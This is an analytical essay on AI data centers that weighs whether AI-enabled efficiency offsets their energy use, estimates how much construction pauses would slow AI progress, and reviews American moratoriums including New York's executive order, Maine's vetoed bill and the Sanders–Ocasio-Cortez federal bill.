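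The research literature is more optimistic, but it mostly examines tools designed to save energy. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% were positive. Only 11% of the studies looked at system-wide effects such as rebound, and barely half of those were positive.

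For the savings to outweigh the cost, several things would have to be true.

AI applications would have to be widely adopted by 2035 to offset data center emissions. If data centers emit a quarter to a third as much as the applications could save at full potential, the applications have to achieve that same share of their potential. A 50% rebound, in which increased use cancels half the savings, raises the share to between half and two thirds.

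AI would also have to cut more pollution than it adds by making polluting industries cheaper to run. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out that oil and gas companies can use the same AI tools to find and extract more fuel.

The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could also add 6 to 19 exajoules of energy demand in 2035, compared with 2.5 to 6 from data centers and possible savings of 13.5. It warns against simply adding these numbers up, because the data center figure is based on detailed tracking and the other two are exploratory. But the range for growth is wide enough that AI could either raise or lower energy use overall.

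He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, modeled full adoption of AI in American workplaces and expect energy use to rise by about 630 TWh of fuel and electricity a year, more than three times the 176 TWh of electricity that American data centers used in 2023. In their model, offices and other commercial buildings use slightly less energy, but factories and freight use much more. The result depends on how much activity grows when AI makes it cheaper. If AI cuts the energy per unit of output by 20%, a 25% rise in output cancels the saving. At the midpoints of their assumptions, AI cuts factories' energy per unit by about 17% and raises output by nearly 60%. They based this very large rise in output on studies of other technologies because nobody has yet estimated the effect for AI in these sectors, and a more conservative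 method halves the total increase in energy use. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI's net effect on energy use is uncertain than that AI will increase it.

Finally, efficiency savings count against a limit only if they depend on the data centers it would stop, and most known savings do not. The models that run buildings and power grids are small, many rely on older techniques, and the IEA says they typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general models driving data center construction. A state that refused every new hyperscale campus could still use AI to cut heating bills in its office buildings. Savings from scientific discoveries might depend more on the new data centers. AI helped one American laboratory screen battery materials in days instead of years, and the IEA's estimate of savings does not include breakthroughs of this kind. An optimist can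 reasonably expect larger models to produce more of them, but nobody can quantify that yet.

### The case that efficiency will catch up

Efficiency gains have held down data centers' energy use before, which supports people who expect them to do so again. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centers might use more than 100 TWh a year by 2011, up from about 61 in 2006. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used no more than about 70 in 2014. Worldwide, over one period of rapid growth, data centers' workload rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026). Energy per unit of work must therefore have fallen by about 61 to 73%.

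Some of today's alarming numbers will surely prove too high as well. In Texas, large customers (about three quarters of them data centers) had requested 63 gigawatts of grid connections by December 2024 and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, and the IEA warns against treating such requests as forecasts.

But optimists have also been wrong. In 2022 a team of Google scientists predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI models "will plateau, then shrink". Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, objects that they looked only at training, and inference now uses more energy than training. The IEA's forecast has held up so far, as data centers' growth in 2025 was in line with its projection. Part of the earlier efficiency gain is also hard to repeat, because operators of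 large sites have already removed most of the waste in cooling.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* includes a High Efficiency Case, in which better chips, software and buildings cut data centers' electricity use in 2035 by more than 15% compared with its central projection. Use would still reach about 970 TWh, twice the 2025 figure. In the Headwinds Case, use levels off at around 700 TWh, 44% above 2025, but much of the reduction from the central projection comes from slow adoption of AI and construction delays. In none of the IEA's cases do data centers use less electricity in 2035 than they do now.

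Even if the world total leveled off, the third premise would not hold for the places that host data centers. A campus with a 100-megawatt connection draws about the same power from the local grid whether its chips answer a million questions a day or a billion, and its owner has a strong incentive to keep them busy. Lower energy per task therefore mostly lets the owner sell more answers. Better cooling and lower overhead do reduce what a site draws from local supplies, and a legal efficiency standard can require them.

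## Whether fewer data centers would mean slower AI

A refused permit slows AI only if companies build less overall, developers end up with less compute, and this reduces the number of experiments or the size of training runs enough to make the next models weaker or later. Companies can soften the effect at each step, so a 12-month pause on permits may delay AI progress by much less than 12 months.

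### Permits, shortages and waiting times

A pause on new sites would leave existing data centers running, even if it were nationwide like the one in the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. If the pause also let companies finish what they have started, the supply of compute would hardly change at first. Latitude Media (2026) reports that a large site typically takes more than a year to get power after its owner secures permits. A county that refuses a permit in early 2027 therefore mostly reduces the compute available in 2028 and later.

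Shortages already slow data center construction, even without a pause. The IEA reported in 2025 that a company can build a data center in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries. Memory chips, gas turbines and transformers are also scarce. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. These figures are a rough guide because they come from a vendor's blog.

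In February 2026 Sightline Climate, a data firm that tracks energy projects, estimated that up to half of the data center projects due that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports the figures behind the estimate. At least 16 gigawatts in about 140 projects were due to open in 2026. Builders had started only about 5 gigawatts, and the other 11 had only been announced, although a site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were delayed. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations, so most of the affected projects were delayed rather than cancelled.

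SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, disputes this. It counts building sites on satellite images, and finds that two large technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis and the firm it disputes both sell this kind of data, so each has an interest in its own count. If SemiAnalysis is right, a pause on new permits would affect fewer of the next two years' projects, because more of them are already under construction.

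Even Sightline's most pessimistic figure, half of 16 gigawatts, would be about a third more than the nearly 6 gigawatts that opened in 2025. Later evidence is mixed. Introl reports that American data center construction has fallen for the first time since 2020, despite record demand. But the IEA's November 2026 outlook slightly raised its projection of data centers' electricity use in 2030, so nine months of shortages had not led the agency to expect less building by then.

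Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because larger projects depend on suppliers that take longer to deliver.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
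| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Long waits slow investment as well as construction. Investors want to see whether one round of spending pays off before they fund a round ten times larger, and longer projects delay that answer. On the 2025 trend, one company would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for these delays moved the date to about 2035. So far, the largest builders' spending has not slowed in this way. Companies in a hurry can also shorten the wait. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

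A pause on permits would add less than its full length to these waits when a project is held up by equipment. Suppose a developer orders a transformer that will arrive in 128 weeks, or about 29 months, and needs 18 months to build the rest of the site. It can start building as late as the middle of the twelfth month and still be ready when the transformer comes, so a 12-month pause that begins on the day of the order would delay the project by about two weeks. A developer would lose the whole year if it already had its transformers and grid connection, or if it refused to order expensive equipment before getting a permit.

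### Getting more compute from the same buildings

Companies can add compute without adding buildings. Each year's new AI hardware does about 40% more calculation per unit of energy than the last, so an owner who replaces every chip with one three years newer gets roughly 2.7 times the compute (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) from the same power supply. The owner has to pay for the chips and may have to rebuild the cooling, because newer racks run hotter. A moratorium on new buildings does not prevent such upgrades unless it covers them too.

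Developers can also move chips from serving users to research. If a developer that uses 40% of its compute for research and 60% for serving users reversed those shares, its research compute would rise by half. A developer whose total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would need about six months of normal growth to get the same increase. Reversing the shares would also cut the developer's capacity to serve users by a third and reduce its revenue, though more efficient software could let the remaining chips handle more requests.

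Epoch AI expected developers to use this option. It estimated in 2025 that they could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. They can't do this indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate compute. A government that wanted to slow AI would need that information to know how much more compute its developers could shift to training.

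Existing sites can handle very large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of the one xAI built to train Grok 3, can perform 10^26 calculations in under six weeks, even at 30% of its peak speed. Larger sites have opened since. A construction pause would not stop a developer with such a site from doing a training run of that size, but it would limit how much else the developer could do at the same time, such as running experiments, trying variants and serving users.

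### The case that capability follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit argument that less compute would mean slower progress. It measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. Compute also grew at a steady exponential rate over roughly the same years.

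Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the compute used in training (*C*) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (*A*):

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

If better algorithms double *A*, a developer needs only half the compute for the same result. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

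Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as the algorithms get better. If *E* stopped growing, the growth rate of *A* would fall toward zero, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, the extra experiments offset this difficulty, and the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*.

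Compute therefore counts twice, once as larger training runs and once as more experiments that improve the algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the two effects add up to a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too, and so the whole multiplier is constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast, and a doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

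Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Models within a family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. After the researchers allowed each family and test its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had used the compute raised this to 95%. The line flattened a little for the largest models, and the researchers do not treat two families as decisive.

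They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, models would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. Reaching 80% reliability on one-month tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would fall in the slow period.

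This result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that experimental compute is the only thing holding back better algorithms. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed set of chips. An appendix adds researchers' labor to the second equation. The result still holds if labor growth slows along with compute growth. But if AI systems do the research, labor could keep growing during a freeze, and the algorithms would keep improving. The freeze would restrain AI researchers too, since they need chips to run on, but every gain in efficiency would let more of them run on each chip.

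The assumption of constant growth has also since weakened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by models that reason at length before answering. If capability sped up without a proportional speedup in compute, the past ratio between them is not fixed, and projections based on it are less reliable.

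### The case that software matters more

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. The evidence appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist. The proposal was that companies agree to limits on their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run, even with no restriction on the speed of its research.

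In Kaplan's data, capability sometimes rose without a better starting model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 127 for GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and gets feedback on the results. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same pretraining loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These gains still required compute, because reinforcement learning uses it too.

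Kaplan's figure has limited implications for data centers. It covers individual training runs, and Anthropic uses much more compute than that. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The claim also covers only "most" models, and the largest Claude models may still have needed more than 10^26 FLOPs, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN's Shortform (2026). Anthropic may also be unusual, since Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, has said publicly that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also expects AI systems to take over more research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

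Kaplan's statement is strong evidence that a developer does not need ever larger training runs, but much weaker evidence about whether it needs ever more experiments. The best public evidence on experiments also comes from Anthropic. AP (2026), citing an assessment by METR, reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast in the fall of 2026 as a year earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR attributes 80% of the speedup to AI's help with research, but argues that the true share is under half. The effects of AI's help and of added compute are hard to separate, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up the work.

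Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling the labor with the same compute makes progress 46% faster, and doubling the compute with the same labor makes it 37% faster. To double the pace with no extra compute, a company would need about 3.5 times the labor. AI systems could supply that labor, and under the formula this could happen repeatedly, so a freeze on compute would slow software progress but never stop it. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors rules that restrict research compute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the inputs.

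Some algorithms also help only at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested algorithmic improvements in small models and found that those that depend on compute made the models worse, and only caught up with the baseline as the models grew. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose part of the benefit of such ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that part is small. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new algorithms look about three times as efficient as last year's when tested in this year's larger training run, and 2.5 times as efficient in a run of last year's size. If compute were frozen, the company would get the 2.5-fold gain, which is still large for one year.

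The Chinese company DeepSeek made progress even though American export controls kept it from getting the best chips. The final training run of its 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI. A site with 100,000 chips supplies that many in 28 hours. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, and restricted chips are a much milder limit than no additional chips. Still, the case supports the conclusion of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

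### Two estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI might speed up its own development, and it includes both compute and labor. In early 2026 one of its developers used it to estimate what would happen if the compute for training and experiments stopped growing. In the simulation without a freeze, under the chosen settings, AI can do all the coding in AI research by 2030 and reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far more capable than any person, 1.3 years later. The developers call the period between those two points the takeoff.

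| Compute stops growing | AI does all the coding | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A freeze from 2029 makes the takeoff about three times slower. A freeze from 2027 also makes the years before the takeoff about four times longer. The earlier freeze has a much larger effect because a freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep the ones they have. By 2029 they would have two more years of chips, and AI would already be close to doing all the coding.

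The slowdown comes mainly from limits on compute for experiments. The developers assume, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times the experimental compute makes research 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times the coding labor only doubles its productivity. Under these assumptions, extra compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. When compute stops growing, software progress gradually slows toward 30% of its usual rate, averaging about half the usual rate over the first dozen years. Larger training runs normally contribute roughly half of all progress, and they stop growing too, so total progress falls to about a quarter of its usual rate.

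These effects are large, but the scenario is extreme because the freeze covers all AI developers, never ends and allows no chip upgrades. The assumptions about productivity are also judgments, and Kaplan's account of recent progress suggests that software matters more than the model implies.

The effect of a temporary limit is simpler to calculate. Suppose total compute stops growing for 12 months and then resumes growing at its old rate. If larger training runs cause half of AI progress, and algorithms keep improving at their usual speed, developers make six months' worth of progress during the freeze and end it six months behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay is 3.6 months if larger runs cause 30% of progress and 8.4 months if they cause 70%.

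Estimates of how much AI progress comes from added training compute center on about half. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year through better algorithms, while the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 53% of the combined gain and compute for 47%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a slower algorithmic gain of 3.5-fold a year, which raises compute's share to 56%. Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated implies a lower share for compute, at least at Anthropic.

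The loss is greater if algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. The last column of the next table shows this case, using Whitfill and colleagues' second equation and assuming that experimental compute had been tripling every year before the freeze and that doubling the experiments doubles progress when ideas are equally hard to find. Algorithms then make about two thirds of their usual progress in the year of the freeze.

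| Share of progress from larger training runs | Delay if algorithms improve as usual | Delay if algorithms depend on experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 8 months |
| 70% | 8.4 months | 9.6 months |

In the last column, the delay keeps growing after the freeze ends, because experimental compute stays a year behind its old path and the algorithms gradually fall a year behind too. Within a few years the delay is close to 12 months in all three rows.

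A 12-month halt to new permits would delay AI by less than these figures, because compute would keep growing. If chip upgrades and projects already under way supplied half of a normal year's growth, the delays in the first column would fall to about 1.8, 3 and 4.2 months. Halts limited to some counties or states would cause even shorter delays where companies could build elsewhere. A pause of several years would slow AI more, because the projects under way would be finished before it ended and developers could not shift compute from users to research a second time.

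### Catching up after a limit ends

Some people who want slower AI still oppose temporary limits. They fear that developers would keep finding better algorithms and raising money during a limit, then use all of it at once when the limit ends, causing a jump in AI capability. The capability that developers could quickly add if they wanted to and the rules allowed it is called overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out what this fear depends on.

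AI Impacts compares two simple models of progress. In one, technology follows an underlying curve, and a developer that stops for two years returns to the curve as soon as it is allowed to continue. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, and the developer stays two years behind. AI Impacts puts the truth somewhere between the two. One test is whether a training run the size of GPT-4's would have produced a much weaker model in 2018 than it did later. If so, developers need years of accumulated knowledge to use large amounts of compute well, and buying the compute after a pause would not fully return them to the curve.

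A full catch-up is also less likely because AI progress helps produce further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract researchers and investors, and help write the code for later models. Developers also learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A pause interrupts all of this. AI Impacts concludes that the usual claim that slowing AI must cause faster progress later is far too strong. It also finds that some kinds of slowing, such as making compute more expensive, clearly do not create an overhang.

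How much a limit slows AI depends heavily on what it limits. A cap on the size of training runs leaves the chips in place. If runs had been growing fivefold a year, developers with enough chips could make them 25 times larger as soon as a two-year cap expired. Voluntary delays work the same way on a smaller scale, because the developer keeps its chips. 机器之心 reported that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and turn to security and alignment research.

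A freeze on construction would leave fewer chips installed, and catching up afterward would take time. A new site needs a year or more to get power, and building many at once would require more transformers, turbines and electricians than the industry normally has. Companies could shorten the delay by using the freeze to buy land, secure grid connections and order equipment, while chip factories kept producing. If enough equipment were waiting in warehouses, two years' worth of sites might open in one year, and most of the delay in compute would disappear. But stockpiling chips is expensive because newer ones soon outperform them, so owners would be more likely to sell them to sites that the freeze does not cover.

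How a limit ends affects the size of the jump. A moratorium with a fixed expiry date encourages companies to be ready to build the day it ends, and a court ruling against the law or a sudden repeal could produce the same rush. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what follows a ceiling, and suggests a ceiling that rises gradually or is replaced by safety tests of large training runs. For data centers, the equivalent of a rising ceiling would be a yearly quota of new grid capacity that grows over time.

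People also disagree about how bad a late jump would be. The objection is that time is most useful when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the systems that worry them and governments can see what they are regulating. If two years of progress arrive at once, neither group gets that time. A supporter of limits can answer that a slower start is still useful if people use it, for instance to build institutions that inspect AI developers, and that a jump back to the old path leaves AI no more advanced than it would have been without the limit. For a government trying to protect a river or a power grid, the problem is the burst of construction after the pause, which would put several years of new demand on the same utilities at once.

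## Pauses on building in the United States

Unlike a ban, a cap or a permit condition, a moratorium is temporary. Governments usually use the time to study a problem or write rules. A developer that wants to build a 100-megawatt campus can never do so where there is a ban. Under a county cap of 500 megawatts, it can build if earlier projects have left enough room. Under a permit condition, it can build if it meets a requirement, such as using dry coolers. Under a moratorium, it has to wait, often without knowing what rules will apply afterward.

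American pauses and proposed pauses differ widely in which approvals they stop, which sites they cover and what ends them. These terms matter more than the name, because a pause with no end date can work as a ban, and one with enough exemptions may not stop any construction.

### New York's executive order

New York adopted the first statewide pause on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order covers data centers that use or could use 50 megawatts or more. When these sites apply to build or expand, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation sets aside their applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. Towns and counties can still issue zoning approvals and building permits, and a developer who needs only those can go ahead with construction.

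Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, notes that the order does not affect approvals that officials must give to anyone who meets fixed requirements. These include registrations and coverage under the state's general permits for water discharges. The guide also suggests that developers consider shrinking a project below 50 megawatts. Splitting a campus into two smaller ones on adjoining sites would not work, because the order counts them together.

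New York's order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as projects whose applications the department had judged complete before July 14. Its stated purpose is to keep ordinary customers from paying for grid upgrades that large users need, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In May 2026 the state grid operator's queue held requests for nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025.

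The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, submits its findings and a final environmental impact statement on data centers. Hochul promised a pause of "up to one year" in a press release, which WebWire published as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), but the order sets no deadline.

### The broader bill

The legislature had passed its own pause on June 4, about six weeks before the order. The Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642) passed the Assembly 102 to 39 and the Senate by more than two to one (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued. As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached Hochul (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers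 Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

The table compares the order with the bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026).

| | Executive Order 62 (in force) | S10642 (passed, not signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| State environmental approvals that stop | Discretionary permits | All permits, registrations and licenses |
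| Local approvals | Continue | Continue |
| Projects that can proceed | Those with a complete application before July 14, 2026 | Those that start construction by the day the law takes effect |
| Exempt sites | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Manufacturing, and research sites that public research institutions control |
| End of the pause | When the impact statement and findings are final | One year after the law takes effect |
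| Subjects of the study | Energy, water, air, noise, disadvantaged communities | The same, plus land, greenhouse gases, electronic waste and public subsidies |
| Lasting rules | None directly, but agencies must consider several | Separate electricity and water rates, renewable power, public hearings, payments to host communities, labor standards |

Shrinking a project from 60 megawatts to 45 would exempt it from the order but not from the bill. The bill would also stop developers from using registrations to avoid the pause. For large sites, the bill isn't always stricter. A 100-megawatt project that has broken ground but has an incomplete application for one state permit must wait under the order, but could continue under the bill. A project with a complete application and no construction could proceed under the order, but would have to wait under the bill. If Hochul signed the bill and left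 her order in place, a large project would have to satisfy both.

The exemptions in New York's executive order and the Senate bill differ more than DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) suggests. It describes both as exempting manufacturing, research, education and medical care, but the Senate's text has no exemption for hospitals or private universities. A private hospital group that wanted a 20-megawatt computing center would therefore have to wait under the bill.

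The bill's pause lasts one year, but the environmental report that is supposed to guide later decisions isn't due for 18 months. If Hochul signed the bill in mid-December 2026, the state could start issuing permits again in December 2027 and receive the report as late as June 2028. Most of the bill's lasting rules don't depend on the report, so the state would still have rules during those six months, but it would be approving sites without the evidence it had paused to collect. The order avoids this problem by tying the end of its pause to the study, but that leaves developers without a date to plan around.

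### How long New York's pause may last

The study seems likely to take more than a year. On September 17, two months after the order, the Public Service Commission, which decides utility cases, published only a draft list of subjects to investigate. The list covers bills, water, air, noise, farmland, wildlife and public health, and the draft requires the state to compare its plans with taking no action, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026).

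On October 16 two legislators, joined by 54 colleagues, asked for a 120-day comment period on the scope of the study and five public hearings. A 120-day period starting September 17 would end in mid-January 2027, leaving the commission about six months to settle the scope, draft the statement, take comments on it, hold a hearing and publish final findings before July 14. Supporters of the pause may not mind if that takes longer. More public participation would improve the study, but it would also extend the freeze without any official having to vote for an extension.

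### How much the order holds up

New York is a small data center market. The New York and New Jersey area had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to figures from the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield cited in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause* (2026). Four hyperscale sites were operating in New York State, and 39 more had applications pending.

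Those 39 sites and the 12 gigawatts in the grid queue are not a reliable count of what the order blocked, because developers often request connections in several places and build in one. The queue grew from six projects in 2022 to 48 proposals at the end of 2025, and the 12 gigawatts they requested are 18 times the capacity operating in the New York and New Jersey area. Counts of the queue also differ. The bill's sponsor found 28 large data centers requesting 9,682 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

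If a third of those 9,682 megawatts would ever have opened, and half of that third still needed a discretionary permit on July 14, the order would hold up about 1,600 megawatts. Both fractions are guesses, but the first is in line with the national record, since Sightline Climate found that builders had started only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due to open in 2026. The delayed capacity would be about 1% of the roughly 148 gigawatts of grid connections that American data centers may need in 2030. Most of it would still open, but late, unless its developers gave up on New York.

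The same caution applies to national totals that campaigners or industry groups publish. A useful count would leave out projects without land, a customer or a source of power, and would separate projects that officials refused from those that developers withdrew for other reasons. It would also record whether the developer built somewhere else.

### Maine's veto

Maine nearly adopted the first statewide pause. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped permits for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027 while a new council studied their effects. Unlike New York's order, the bill would also have stopped towns and counties from approving them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24.

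Governor Mills considered a moratorium appropriate because of what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. She vetoed the bill because it would have stopped one project, a data center at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had closed in 2023, and the town had lost hundreds of jobs. Mills (2026) wrote in her veto message that the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had asked for an exemption, and that she would have signed the bill if it had included one. Legislators had voted the exemption down.

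The developer of the Jay project estimates that it would cost $550 million and create up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). That is about $3.7 million of investment for each permanent job, but 150 jobs matter a good deal to a small town that has just lost its main employer.

Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power and opposed the veto, called Mills's concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Mills vetoed the pause during her primary campaign for the US Senate, although nearly all the Democrats in Maine's legislature had supported it. The pause's backers were well short of the two thirds needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes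 Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Her argument for the exemption seems reasonable to me. Both New York measures also exempt projects that are far enough along, and a town that wants a project has a better claim to an exemption than a town that is fighting a project. Maine had only nine data centers, so it had little to lose by pausing construction elsewhere in the state. Still, neither side took the compromise that was available. The legislature lost the whole pause by refusing the exemption, and the veto blocked the pause in every other town to save one project.

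### The federal bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction of AI data centers nationwide. The pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

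The later law would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI does not harm communities or the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, as w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports. Without this restriction, American companies could respond to the pause by shipping their chips abroad.

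The bill's moratorium applies to "construction or upgrading", and the House version that Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June also covers expansions of existing sites, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Owners could keep buying new chips if "upgrading" meant only larger buildings or bigger grid connections. If it included replacing old chips in existing buildings, a major source of extra compute, the bill would slow AI far more than a pause on new sites would.

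New York's order is mainly about utility bills, water and the grid, while the federal bill is also meant to slow AI. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill as a pause in the development of AI "to ensure the safety of humanity". Restricting buildings is an indirect way to slow AI, but buildings are much easier to see from outside than research is.

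The condition for ending the pause is also a bargaining tactic. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, so they have little reason to want an AI law. Under the bill, they could build again only after Congress had acted, so they would probably lobby for a law. But Congress might take many years to agree on such a broad law, and the pause would then in practice be a ban. Congress could repeal the pause, but that would also take a majority, and a president who supported the pause could veto the repeal.

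WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors announced it.

### Counties, cities and voters

Most American pauses are local. By July 2026 local governments had adopted more than 100 moratoriums, according to the law firm Linklaters, and state legislators had filed more than 300 bills about data centers in over 30 states. About a dozen states considered a pause or ban. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and nearly 20,000 cities and towns, so well under 1% of them have paused building. Most of the others have probably never had a proposal to consider.

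Counting moratoriums gives the same weight to a county that stopped a gigawatt campus and one that acted before any developer had asked to build there. The pauses also vary in length. One Maryland county adopted a two-year pause in July 2026, while Hochul announced a one-year pause. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch had originally proposed three years for New York.

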